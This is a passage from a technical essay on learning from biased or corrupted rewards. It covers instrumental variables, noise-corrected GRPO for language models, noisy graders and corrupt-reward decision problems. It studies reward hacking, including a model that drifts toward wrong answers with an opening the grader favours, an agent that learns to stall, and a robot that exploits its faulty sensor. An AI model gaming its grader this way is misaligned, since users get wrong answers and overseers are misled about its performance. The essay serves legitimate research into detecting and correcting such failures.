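The simulated noise depends on only one part of the action, whereas in the example Li and colleagues use to introduce reinforcement bias, the noise is βa², which depends on the whole action. For the delivery platform, a valid instrument would have to be a part of the bonus that changes how riders work without tempting them to coax good ratings out of customers.

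Suppose the advertising manager records her random amount u and uses s·u as an instrument for s·a. An instrumental estimate is the true value plus the covariance of the instrument with the noise, divided by its covariance with the feature:

Cov(su, βa²) / Cov(su, sa) = 2βθ·E[s²]·τ² / (E[s²]·τ²) = 2βθ

Her estimate is θ* + 2βθ, so she settles at θ*/(1 − 2β). At β = 0.3 this is 0.625, compared with 0.357 if she had neither explored nor used an instrument. Ordinary regression produced an error this large only with a lot of random variation. The instrument produces it with any amount, because it discards the variation that came from visitors, where the noise rose more slowly.

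Choosing another random part of the budget doesn't help. Write a = z + y, where z is random with a symmetric distribution around zero and y is everything else. Then

Cov(z, βa²) = 2β · Var(z) · E[y]

This is zero only if z never varies or if the rest of the budget averages zero. An instrument has to change the action without changing the noise, but here changing the action changes the noise. Last month's budget fails as an instrument for the same reason if large budgets tend to follow large budgets.

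The manager could instead vary the state while holding the action fixed. If she buys exactly 1 unit of advertising every month, the average noise stays at 0.3. After adding back the cost, she observes 1.3 on average in months with 4 visitors and 1.8 in months with 6. The difference is 0.5 for 2 extra visitors, or 0.25 each, which is the true θ*. A change in search ranking could vary the number of visitors, but this works only if she doesn't adjust her budget in response. Under her usual rule, a = θs, the budget would change with the number of visitors and bring the bias back.

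This works because the noise in this case depends on visitors only through the budget. If consumer sentiment links the noise to visitors directly, she instead needs an experiment in which budgets vary independently of visitors. She therefore has to know what causes the error before she can choose an experiment.

She can also use her knowledge of costs to remove the bias. Once she varies her budget at random, she can add a² to the regression as a second feature. Its coefficient will be β after she has added back the cost. She knows the true reward has no such term, so she can subtract it as noise. If she didn't know what the ads cost, she couldn't distinguish this noise from a lower price of advertising. As in the corrupted-reward problems of Everitt and colleagues, the missing information has to come from outside the rewards.

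### Instruments in bandit problems

The evidence on instruments is clearer in bandit problems. In a linear bandit, each option has a list of features x, and its reward is β·x plus noise, where β is now a list of unknown coefficients. Standard algorithms assume the noise is unrelated to the features. Zhang, Chen and Singh (2022), in *Causal Bandits*, give the example of a platform that recommends products whose owners set the prices. If owners raise prices when they expect high demand, the price is correlated with demand the platform can't see.

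Researchers judge bandit algorithms by their regret, the total reward an agent loses compared with always choosing the best option. An agent that settles on the wrong option loses a similar amount in every round, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds T. A good algorithm's regret grows more slowly than T, so its average loss per round falls toward zero.

Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, ε-BanditIV, replaces ordinary regression with two-stage least squares. They prove that its expected regret is at most of order k√T, up to logarithmic factors, where k is the number of instruments and T is the number of rounds. A hundred times as many rounds would raise this bound only about tenfold. They also prove that the estimated coefficients converge to the true ones and have approximately normal errors in large samples, so an analyst can test whether a feature matters.

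Della Vecchia and Basu adapt the OFUL algorithm ("optimism in the face of uncertainty, linear"), which keeps a region of plausible coefficients and picks the option that would be best under the most favourable coefficients in that region. OFUL-IV centres the region on an online two-stage estimate. Its regret over T rounds is of order √(d_x·d_z·T)·log T, where d_x and d_z are the numbers of features and instruments. When these numbers are equal, the regret is of the same order as ordinary OFUL's when the noise is unrelated to the features.

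Both bandit papers compare their methods with algorithms that explore without using instruments, a comparison missing from the IV-Q-learning experiments. Della Vecchia and Basu report lower regret for OFUL-IV than for OFUL when the noise is correlated with the features. Zhang and colleagues report that ε-BanditIV did better than OFUL and Thompson sampling, which picks options according to the probability that they are best. They used synthetic data and data from real-time advertising auctions, where the advertiser chooses a bid but the auction determines who sees the ad.

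Whether an agent should use the corrected coefficients depends on what the noise is. Zhang and colleagues assume that the average reward for given features is β·x and that the noise is correlated with the features. These assumptions conflict, because the first implies that the noise is uncorrelated with the features. The conflict matters when the agent chooses an option. If a product is expensive because its owner foresees a rush of buyers, the high price predicts real sales, and a platform that wants sales has good reason to recommend the product. Ordinary regression includes that signal in its estimates, while the instrumental method is designed to exclude it. The corrected coefficients are right if the platform sets the price itself, since raising the price wouldn't cause the rush, or if the extra reward is only an error in the records.

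## Can the observed reward be corrected from known error rates?

The advertising manager removed the noise from her estimate by using the cost of ads, which she knew from outside her records. Designers of some learning systems can instead check a sample of rewards by hand and count how many are wrong. If the unchecked rewards are wrong just as often, a short formula removes the average error without an instrument.

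The main use today is in training language models, through a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model answers a maths problem or writes a program, and an automatic grader compares the result with an answer key or runs tests on it. The observed reward R is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The false-positive rate ρ0 is how often the grader accepts a wrong answer, and the false-negative rate ρ1 is how often it rejects a right one. The reward bias is therefore ρ0 for wrong answers and −ρ1 for right ones, which favours wrong answers.

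### An unbiased substitute

Let the true reward r be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average observed reward is then

E[R | r] = ρ0 + (1 − ρ0 − ρ1)·r

For a wrong answer this is ρ0, and for a right one it is 1 − ρ1. Write J for 1 − ρ0 − ρ1, which is the gap between the two pass rates. Solving for r and putting the actual grade in place of its average gives a corrected reward:

r̂ = (R − ρ0) / J

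Wang and colleagues introduced this substitute to reinforcement learning in a 2018 preprint, adapting it from work by Natarajan and colleagues on mislabelled training data.

With ρ0 = 0.1 and ρ1 = 0.2, J is 0.7. The corrected reward is 0.9/0.7 = 1.286 for a pass and −0.1/0.7 = −0.143 for a fail. A right answer passes 80% of the time, so its average corrected reward is 0.8 × 1.286 − 0.2 × 0.143 = 1. A wrong answer passes 10% of the time, so its average is 0.

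The correction fails only when J is zero, because right and wrong answers then pass equally often. Even if a grader is always wrong (J = −1), someone who knows this can recover the true reward by reversing its verdicts. In the inverted world of Everitt and colleagues, the agent can't make this correction because it has no outside information about the error rates.

The method extends to rewards with more than two levels. A confusion matrix lists how often each true reward is observed as each level, and inverting it gives a substitute for every observed level. Suppose the possible rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1, and the only error is that a true 0.5 is observed as 1 in 20% of cases. The substitute for an observed 0.5 is then 0.375, because 0.8 × 0.375 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.5. The correction can change which action looks better. An action that always earns 0.5 has an average observed reward of 0.6, so it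 looks better than one that earns 1 with probability 0.55 and otherwise 0. After the correction, their averages are 0.5 and 0.55, so the second action correctly ranks higher.

### What the correction costs

A single corrected reward is far from the true reward, even though the average is correct. Its variance for a wrong answer is ρ0(1 − ρ0)/J², which is 0.18 in the first example. With ρ0 = 0.4 and ρ1 = 0.5, J is only 0.1, so a pass counts as 6, a fail counts as −4, and the variance is 24.

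Wang and colleagues prove that for pass/fail rewards the variance of the corrected reward is at most 4/J². Their guarantee for a version of Q-learning requires up to 1/J² times as many samples as learning from true rewards, which is about 2 times as many at J = 0.7 and 100 times as many at J = 0.1.

The grader's errors create the need for more graded answers, and the correction does not add to it. Suppose one policy answers correctly 50% of the time and another 60%. With ρ0 = 0.1 and ρ1 = 0.2, their answers pass 45% and 52% of the time. The correction scales the difference from 7 percentage points back up to 10, but it scales the random error by the same factor. To tell the policies apart, a designer needs about twice as many graded answers as with a perfect grader, whether or not she corrects the grades.

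### When it changes what the agent learns

If the error rates are the same for all answers, the average observed reward is ρ0 + J·r. As long as J is positive, this ranks answers in the same order as r, and the correction doesn't change that order. A learner that gives one answer and receives one grade therefore has the same best policy under the observed reward as under r.

Correction does matter when the agent is graded repeatedly in a task it can end. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and ends the task, while a wrong answer earns 0 and lets the agent try again. With γ = 0.99, ρ0 = 0.1 and ρ1 = 0.2, answering wrongly forever yields an observed total of 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10, compared with 0.8 for answering correctly, so an agent trained on uncorrected rewards learns to stall. With corrected rewards, stalling is worth 0 and the right answer is worth 1.

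This may partly explain why the correction did well in video games, where rewards arrive throughout an episode. Wang and colleagues tested it on five Atari games with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. They report that the correction raised average scores by 84.6% at an error rate of 10% and by 80.8% at 30%.

A language model that writes one complete answer per prompt is in the single-grade case. In a policy-gradient method, adding a constant to every reward leaves the average update unchanged, and multiplying every reward by 1/J makes each step longer. The correction does both, so it should act like a higher learning rate.

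### How GRPO cancels the correction

Many of these models train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. It is a policy-gradient method that replaces the critic with a comparison between answers:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt.
2. The grader scores each one.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
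4. The model's parameters change so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely.

GRPO also uses clipping to limit how far one update can move the policy. A further term penalises the model for drifting from its starting version, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

Suppose three answers in a group of eight pass. The average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so each passing answer has an advantage of 1.29 and each failing answer has an advantage of −0.77. With the corrected rewards of 1.286 and −0.143, the average becomes 0.393 and the standard deviation 0.692. The advantages are still 1.29 and −0.77, because subtracting the average removes the shift by ρ0 and dividing by the standard deviation removes the factor 1/J.

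Under GRPO, the noise leaves the direction of each prompt's gradient correct but still changes how much each prompt counts in the overall update. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) shows that the noise multiplies each prompt's gradient by J·σ/σ̃, where σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards and σ̃ that of the observed ones. With ρ0 = 0.1 and ρ1 = 0.2, this factor is 0.70 for a prompt that the model solves half the time, 0.47 for one it solves 90% of the time and 0.17 at 99%.

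The KL penalty makes the size of the gradient matter too. In a simplified problem with one prompt and no division by the standard deviation, the starting model is right half the time and the penalty has strength β. The policy that best balances reward against the penalty is right with odds of exp(J/β) to 1. At β = 0.5, it is right 88% of the time with a perfect grader (J = 1) but only 80% at J = 0.7. Correcting the rewards brings the figure back to 88%, and so does lowering β to 0.35.

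### Backward and forward corrections

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways to keep a correction from cancelling. Their backward correction takes r̂, subtracts the average for the other answers in the group, and divides by a fixed or slowly changing number instead of the group's standard deviation.

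The forward correction needs only ρ1. It gives every pass a weight of ρ1 and every fail a weight of ρ1 − 1, or 0.2 and −0.8 when ρ1 = 0.2. A right answer then has an average weight of zero, and a wrong one has an average weight of −J. The updates make wrong answers less likely, which leaves more probability for right ones.

The forward weight is the raw reward minus the constant 1 − ρ1. Subtracting a constant doesn't change the average gradient, so any other number in place of ρ1 would give the same direction on average, as Cai and colleagues acknowledge. The constant can still matter in practice. For example, when all eight answers to a prompt fail, ordinary GRPO makes no change because no answer beats the average, whereas the forward correction pushes down the probability of all eight.

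Cai and colleagues trained four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and tested them on six sets of maths problems. They report that, with artificial noise of ρ0 = 0.1 and ρ1 = 0.2, both corrections did better than uncorrected GRPO and nearly as well as training on clean rewards. When they deliberately gave the algorithms wrong error rates, the backward correction got worse if the assumed rates were too high, because this makes the assumed J too small. The forward correction was barely affected, which is consistent with its constant making no difference on average.

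Some of the damage in the uncorrected runs looks like instability. Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9 to 43.9 after uncorrected noisy training, while the corrected runs stayed near 74. At J = 0.7 the average gradient still points towards right answers, so slow learning can't explain the loss of an unrelated skill. The corrected runs also changed how the algorithm scales its updates, so isolating the effect of correcting for the error rates would require an uncorrected run with the same scaling.

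Cai and colleagues also worked with the actual errors of a rule-based checker, which compares final answers and can reject a correct answer because of its format. They sent a random tenth of the rejected answers to TinyV, a small language model that judges whether each answer was correct. One method, "appeals", just restored the reward whenever TinyV overturned a rejection. The other also used the overturned cases to estimate ρ1 for the forward correction. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved in a single attempt.

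| Model | Before training | Rule-based checker | Language model as grader | Appeals | Appeals with forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The forward correction beat the plain checker by 1.4 to 2.4 points. When each model had eight attempts per problem, the correction was ahead for two models and slightly behind for the other two. Appeals without the correction did worse than the plain checker for three of the four models, although overturning false rejections should make the rewards more accurate, possibly because TinyV accepted too many wrong answers.

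### Restoring the scale of the gradient

El Mansouri and colleagues start from the same cancellation. One of their solutions is Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With this variant, the corrected reward restores the average gradient to the size it would have with clean rewards.

For ordinary GRPO, El Mansouri and colleagues divide by an estimate of the standard deviation of the true rewards. They estimate the variance by subtracting the part due to the grader's errors from the variance of the corrected rewards. For a prompt the model solves half the time, with ρ0 = 0.1 and ρ1 = 0.2, the corrected rewards have a variance of 0.505. Subtracting the 0.255 due to errors leaves 0.25, the true value. In small groups the estimate can be poor. If one answer in a group of eight passes, with ρ0 = 0.2 and ρ1 = 0.3, the estimated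 variance is −0.11, although a variance can't be negative. They replace negative estimates with a small positive number.

They tested Dr. GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with artificial noise. These are some of the results, as percentages of problems solved:

| Model | ρ0, ρ1 | Clean rewards | Noisy, uncorrected | Noisy, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.1, 0.2 | 74.3 | 69.4 | 71.2 |
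| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.4, 0.5 | 74.3 | 48.4 | 56.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.1, 0.2 | 65.7 | 59.8 | 71.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4, 0.5 | 65.7 | 35.0 | 38.5 |

El Mansouri and colleagues found that the correction helped at every noise level they tried. In the third row, the model did better than with clean rewards, which removing a bias can't explain. They suggest that the correction acts as a regulariser, a source of variation that helps a model generalise. The improvement may instead have come from larger updates that suited this model. The comparison can't rule this out because the uncorrected training used the original scale.

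They then replaced the artificial noise with real reward models, which are language models trained to score answers. They measured error rates of 0.216 and 0.324 for one reward model and 0.020 and 0.392 for another, and the correction added 2.3 to 6.7 points on GSM8K. On programming problems, a third reward model accepted 53% of wrong programs and rejected 23% of correct ones. There, the correction raised one trained model's score from 9.0% to 10.5% and another's from 8.6% to 8.7%.

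One comparison suggests caution about gains of this size. El Mansouri and colleagues also ran ordinary GRPO with the corrected reward but kept the usual division by the reward's standard deviation. By their own argument, these runs should match uncorrected training. With the first reward model, however, the uncorrected run scored 76.5% and the run with only the reward corrected scored 72.8%. If the two procedures are equivalent, this 3.7-point gap is probably chance variation between runs, and it is larger than the 2.7 points by which their full method beat the uncorrected run. They instead take the lower score as confirmation that both parts of their method are necessary.

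### When learning goes into reverse

In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri and colleagues find that the noisy learner settles at a strictly worse policy. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) conclude that noise usually changes only the speed of learning. Both can be right, because the first paper includes a KL penalty of fixed strength and the main analysis in the second has none. When there is a penalty, a weaker reward signal leaves the model closer to where it started, whereas without one even a weak signal eventually brings it to the policy it would have learned without noise.

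For one prompt with one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer, Rad and colleagues derive the speed at which the share p of wrong answers changes:

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ̃) · p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate and J is Youden's index, the true-positive rate (1 − ρ1) minus the false-positive rate. If J is positive, the share of wrong answers falls to zero. If J is zero, the share doesn't change on average. If J is negative, wrong answers pass more often than right ones, and their share rises to one.

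They tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and flipping the test results at fixed rates. Each figure is the average of five runs of 1,410 steps, without a KL penalty. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

| J | ρ0 | ρ1 | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
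| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% |

The reversal happened where the theory puts it. At J = 0.7, uncorrected GRPO kept nearly three-quarters of the improvement that clean rewards gave.

The two rows with J = 0.3 also fit the formula. At the start, about 87% of answers are wrong. When the grader rejects most right answers but accepts no wrong ones, few answers pass, so σ̃ is about 0.19. When it accepts 70% of wrong answers, σ̃ is about 0.44. The formula therefore predicts learning more than twice as fast in the first case, and the measured gains were 3.2 and 1.8 points. The advantage reverses late in training. Rad and colleagues show that the share of wrong answers eventually falls as 1/t² if the grader never rejects a right answer, but only as 1/t if it sometimes does. Reducing that share from 1% to 0.1% therefore takes ten times the total training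 time if the grader sometimes rejects right answers, and about three times if it never does.

The collapse at J = −0.1 was much faster than expected from the formula. The predicted initial drift is less than a third as strong as in the run with ρ0 = 0.7, yet the model lost 12.6 points and that run gained 1.8. Rad and colleagues think longer answers may partly explain this, since an answer that hits the length limit earns zero even if it was heading toward a correct solution.

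### Agents that operate a computer

Some tasks have no answer key. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, trained UI-TARS, an agent that works from screenshots by clicking and typing. A second model, Qwen2-VL-7B, judged from the instruction and the final screenshot whether the agent had completed the task.

They set aside a third of their 7,560 tasks to measure the grader's error rates on each operating system, then trained with PPO on the rest. With a separate agent for each system, the success rates were:

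| Benchmark | Before training | Raw grades | Corrected grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| macOSWorld | 8.4% | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Windows Agent Arena | 33.1% | 35.7% | 44.2% |
| OSWorld (Linux) | 28.3% | 41.8% | 43.2% |

A single agent trained on all three systems gained only 1.4 to 2.0 points from the correction. Sumyk and Kosovan report single figures without error margins, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference is chance. Within one operating system, the correction is again a fixed shift and rescaling of one final grade. If it helped, it probably did so by changing how PPO behaved on limited data. Sumyk and Kosovan note that the wider range of the corrected rewards can affect PPO's stability.

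### When the error depends on the answer

All these corrections assume that every wrong answer has the same chance of passing, but real graders accept some kinds of wrong answers more often than others. Cai and colleagues cite research in which language models used as graders accepted between 35% and 66.8% of wrong answers that began with "Let's solve this problem step by step".

Suppose a designer has measured ρ0 = ρ1 = 0.1, but wrong answers with a certain opening pass 60% of the time. Their average corrected reward is

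(0.6 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.625

The true reward for a wrong answer with the favoured opening is zero. Right answers still earn 1, but on a hard problem the model can't simply choose to be right. If an honest attempt succeeds 30% of the time, its corrected reward averages 0.3, and the model earns more by giving a wrong answer with the favoured opening. This happens even though J is positive for both kinds of wrong answer.

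Cai and colleagues' theory covers this case. If the grader's errors depend on features of the answer other than its correctness, a bias remains, equal to the covariance between the correction weights and the direction of the update. They also ran a test in which the false-negative rate was 5% for answers in a standard format and 45% for others, and the false-positive rate ρ0 was 20% for both. Uncorrected training lowered the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 20.3 to 17.6, while the two corrections raised it to 31.2 and 31.9. However, every right answer in this test was more likely to pass than any wrong one (at least 55%, compared with 20%), and the model could pass most often by answering correctly in the standard format.

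The outcome is different if one kind of wrong answer passes more often than right answers do. Suppose a model can give three kinds of answer:

- **Right:** passes 90% of the time and makes up 50% of answers at the start.
- **Ordinary wrong:** passes 10% of the time and makes up 49%.
- **Favoured wrong:** passes 95% of the time and makes up 1%.

One update rule multiplies each share by exp(pass rate) in every round, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. Rad and colleagues derive a rule of this form for updates that penalize moving away from the current policy.

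| Round | Right | Ordinary wrong | Favoured wrong | Average pass rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 49.0% | 1.0% | 51% | 12% |
| 5 | 95.8% | 1.7% | 2.5% | 89% | 60% |
| 8 | 96.9% | 0.2% | 2.9% | 90% | 91% |
| 40 | 87.1% | 0.0% | 12.9% | 91% | 95% |
| 78 | 50.3% | 0.0% | 49.7% | 92% | 95% |
| 100 | 25.2% | 0.0% | 74.8% | 94% | 95% |

Training looks like a success for eight rounds, as right answers replace ordinary mistakes. The favoured error also becomes more common. Its ratio to right answers grows by a factor of exp(0.05) per round, so closing the 50-fold gap takes ln(50)/0.05, or about 78 rounds. The average pass rate rises throughout, just as the advertising manager's observed reward rose while her profit fell.

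The condition Rad and colleagues found still holds in each round, but J is no longer constant. It starts at 0.9 − 0.12 = 0.78. The grader never changes, but training removes the wrong answers it catches and leaves the ones it misses, so its false-positive rate rises. Right answers stop gaining in round 8, when that rate passes 90% and J becomes negative.

Correcting the reward with the assumed error rates of 0.1 makes the favoured error overtake right answers sooner, after about 63 rounds instead of 78, because the correction divides every difference in pass rate by 0.8. The favoured error's average corrected reward is 0.85/0.8 = 1.06, compared with 1 for a right answer.

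The number of rounds depends heavily on the update rule. In the penalty-free version of GRPO that Rad and colleagues analyse, an answer's growth also depends on its own share, so a favoured error that starts at 1% would at first fall behind right answers and take far longer to overtake them. But a real model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so a trick that works on many of them could spread faster than in this one-prompt calculation.

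### Measuring the error rates again during training

A designer could measure the error rates repeatedly. Rad and colleagues mention that both rates may drift as the model and the grader change, but leave this for future work. Sumyk and Kosovan warn that a better agent reaches different screens, on which the grader may make different mistakes. Both papers use fixed rates in their experiments.

El Mansouri and colleagues also measure the error rates once, before training. They take right answers and corrupt half of them by changing numbers in maths solutions or adding bugs to programs, so the resulting ρ0 applies to artificial mistakes. The model's own mistakes may look nothing like these, so in the three-answer example such a test could easily return 10% and miss the favoured error.

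The appeals procedure of Cai and colleagues does update its estimate during training. Suppose the checker accepts 400 answers and rejects 600 in one step. TinyV examines about 60 of the rejected answers and overturns 15. Scaling up to all 600 gives 150 false negatives, so the estimate of ρ1 is 150/(150 + 400), or 27%. To smooth out chance variation, the procedure keeps a running average, giving each new estimate a weight of 10% and the previous average 90%.

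This procedure tracks only false negatives. It treats every answer that the checker accepts as right, so it would ignore the favoured error in 95% of cases. The estimate also depends on TinyV's accuracy. In the run with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, TinyV rechecked 9.3% of all answers and overturned the checker's rejection in 27% of those. If TinyV rechecked the standard one in ten rejected answers, the checker was rejecting about 93% of all answers, and the formula gives a false-negative rate of nearly 80%. Either the checker rejected most of the right answers or TinyV accepted many wrong ones.

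Finding false positives requires checking accepted answers with a more reliable method, and even then the share of accepted answers that are right can mislead. In the three-answer example, that share rises from 88% at the start to 97% in round 8, so a designer who tracked only that figure would think the grader was improving. The warning sign is the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts. But by round 8 only about 3% of answers are wrong, so a random sample of 1,000 answers would contain only about 30 from which to estimate that rate.

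The designer can't simply put the new rate into the formula either. By round 40, ρ0 is 0.95 and J is −0.05, so a pass counts as −1 and a fail as 19. Right answers again earn 1 on average and favoured errors 0, as intended. But ordinary wrong answers, which fail 90% of the time, now earn 17 on average, so training would make them more common again. Cai and colleagues keep the estimated J above a small positive number so that it can't go negative, but then the favoured error still earns more than a right answer. A measured J near zero is therefore a reason to stop training or change the grader, for example by retraining a learned grader on the model's recent answers.

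Separate error rates for each kind of answer would solve the problem in principle. The designer would have to recognise the favoured opening and measure the pass rates of right and wrong answers that use it. If right ones pass 99% of the time and wrong ones 95%, J for this group is 0.04. A pass then counts as 1.25 and a fail as −23.75. This correction is accurate on average but has about 200 times the variance of the correction for ordinary wrong answers. If right and wrong answers pass equally often, the grade can't distinguish them, and the designer needs another way to check such answers.

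## Would a learner that models its environment do better?

A model-based learner plans with its own estimates of transitions and rewards. It often needs less data than a model-free learner because it can reuse each observation in many simulated plans. But if it learns its reward estimates from biased rewards, planning will optimize for those biased rewards instead of the true ones.

### The same data lead to the same wrong policy

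In the earlier example with actions A and B, whose true rewards are 1.0 and 0.8, a model-based learner averages the observed rewards and estimates 1.0 for A and 1.1 for B. It also learns, correctly, that both actions lead back to the same state. When it solves the Bellman equation with these estimates, it gets the same values as Q-learning, so it always chooses B.

The same happens with many states. The learner's transition estimates converge to the true probabilities, because reward noise doesn't affect which state comes next. But its reward estimates converge to r + b, so it ends up planning for the same objective as tabular Q-learning.

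The advertising manager is a model-based learner, since she estimates θ and then calculates the budget that would be best if that estimate were correct. A more flexible model would have worked less well for her, as the case of β = 0.3 showed.

A learner that models its environment is still limited by its data, which determine only the sum r + b. Subtracting any function f(s,a) from r and adding it to b leaves every prediction about observed rewards unchanged. Statisticians therefore call r and b unidentified.

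A Bayesian learner can still form an opinion about r, but that opinion depends permanently on its prior beliefs. Suppose it trusts A's readings completely. For B, it expects a true reward of 0.5 with a variance of 1, and a bias of 0 with a variance of v, both normally distributed. After endless tries it knows that the two add up to 1.1, which is 0.6 more than it expected. It divides this surprise in proportion to the variances, so its estimate of B's true reward is

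0.5 + 0.6/(1 + v)

With v = 1 the estimate is 0.8, and the learner picks A. With v = 0.1 the estimate is 1.05, and the learner picks B. The choice switches at v = 0.2, and more data can't move v across that threshold because v describes what the learner believed before its first observation.

### What can separate the reward from its bias

A model helps if it represents r and b separately and the designer has outside evidence about one of them. The most direct evidence is a trusted measurement. Suppose an accountant finds that the manager's true profit averages 0.5 in months with 4 visitors and 1 unit of advertising. The manager's records show an average of 1 for those months, so the average noise is 0.5. If she knows that the noise has the form βa², she can conclude that β = 0.5 and correct all her other records too.

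If she doesn't know the form, one audit isn't enough, because noise that depended only on the number of visitors could also average 0.5 in those months. After her budget changes, a second audit of months with 4 visitors would show whether the noise changes with her spending.

Knowledge of how the sensor works can also help. If the robot's designers know that water short-circuits its reward sensor, they can build its model to exclude every reading taken while the robot is wet. This removes the false maximum but leaves the true reward of showering unknown, so the designers have to supply a value or tell the robot to stay out of the shower.

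Demonstrations are a third kind of evidence. If an expert who knows the true rewards chooses A over B, then A must be at least as good, and B's 0.1 lead in the observed rewards must come from bias. The choice shows the order of the two true rewards but not the size of the gap. It also misleads the learner if the expert chose A out of habit.

### Corrupt-reward decision problems

Everitt and colleagues study how much an agent can achieve with weaker outside information. Their corrupt-reward decision problem is a Markov decision process with finite sets of states, actions and rewards, plus a corruption function C. This function takes the state and the true reward and returns the observed reward:

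R(s) = C(s, r(s))

All rewards lie between 0 and 1. C returns 1 in the shower, whatever the true reward is, and returns the true reward in the laboratory. The agent doesn't know r or C.

Corruption here depends on the state and only indirectly on the agent's actions. Those actions determine which states the agent reaches, so it can cause corruption by walking into the shower. If an action itself distorts the reading, the designer can include the latest action in the state. The function C is fixed, however, and Everitt and colleagues leave open the case in which the agent can alter it.

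Their earlier no-free-lunch theorem shows that if every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. Regret is the true reward lost over t steps.

The proof compares the original world with the inverted one, where each true reward r becomes 1 − r. A policy behaves identically in both, so if it earns a total of G over t steps in the original, it earns t − G in the inverted one.

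Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy can earn in the original world. The best total in the inverted world is then t − m. The policy's regret is M − G in the original world and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the inverted world. The two regrets add up to M − m, so the larger is at least (M − m)/2. Choosing the original world to make M − m as large as possible gives the theorem.

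Suppose the robot acts for 100 steps in a world where baking earns 1 and showering earns 0. If it bakes for 70 steps, its regret is 30 in that world and 70 in the inverted one. If it divides its time equally, its regret is 50 in both.

With more options, the worst case is worse than the theorem's factor of one half. Suppose the agent can stay on any of 25 tiles. It spends at most 1/25 of its time on at least one of them, and if corruption is unrestricted, that tile could be the only one with a true reward. Ignoring travel time, the agent would then miss at least 96% of the reward it could have earned.

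The theorem covers every policy that chooses actions from past states, actions and observed rewards, so it also applies to a learner that builds a model of its environment from that history.

### When most readings are correct

Everitt and colleagues next assume that some states are certainly safe and that at most q of the others, the risky states, are corrupt. They also make the environment easy by assuming that the agent can reach every state and stay there, and that high rewards are common. For example, at least half of the risky states must have a true reward of 0.5 or more.

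A Bayesian agent can maximise the observed reward it expects, or it can treat observed rewards only as evidence and maximise the true reward it expects. Both kinds of agent can still do almost as badly as possible. With n risky states and q of at least 2, their long-run regret per step is 1 − 1/n in some problems.

For example, suppose six risky states have observed rewards of 1/6, 2/6 and so on up to 1, and the agent settles on the state that shows 1. With only two corrupt readings, the true reward of that state might be 1/6 and the true reward of the state that shows 1/6 might be 1. The agent would then earn 1/6 per step when it could earn 1, a regret of 5/6. Whichever state the agent prefers, there is a similar world in which that state has the lowest true reward.

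This is a worst-case result. The second agent may have good reason to consider such a swap unlikely, and if its prior is accurate, it does as well as possible on average. But it can't learn from its rewards whether it is in the worst case. The safe states don't help, because a correct reading in the laboratory gives it information only about the laboratory.

A bound on the size of the errors would help. If no observed reward differed from the true one by more than 0.05, staying in the state with the highest observed reward would earn at most 0.1 less true reward per step than staying in the best state. Everitt and colleagues reject this assumption because all their examples violate it.

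### Quantilisation

An agent can also reduce the damage by optimising less. In quantilisation, it chooses at random among options that look good enough, instead of taking the one that looks best. In the simplest version, the agent visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one of them at random and stays there.

Suppose there are N states, of which at most q are corrupt. The assumption about common high rewards ensures that at least (1 − δ)N states make the list. The chance of picking a corrupt one is then at most q/[(1 − δ)N], so the expected true reward per step is at least

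δ · ( 1 − q/[(1 − δ)N] )

A higher δ raises the reward from an honest state but shortens the list, which makes a corrupt pick more likely. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √(q/N), which gives

long-run regret per step ≤ 1 − (1 − √(q/N))²

If one of 1,000 states is corrupt, δ is 0.968, at least 32 states qualify, and the regret is at most about 0.06. If one state in 25 is corrupt, δ is 0.8 and the regret bound is 0.36. If a quarter of the states are corrupt, the bound rises to 0.75.

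Everitt and colleagues tested this in the simulation from the first section, a grid of 25 tiles. Besides the corrupt tile (observed reward 1, true reward 0), the grid had one, two or four goal tiles with a reward of 0.9, and empty tiles with a reward of 0.1. They included ordinary Q-learning in the comparison, along with a softmax version that picks actions with higher estimated values more often. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps. The last column shows what choosing evenly among the qualifying tiles would earn.

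| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.8 | Even choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.378 | 0.133 | 0.049 | 0.45 |
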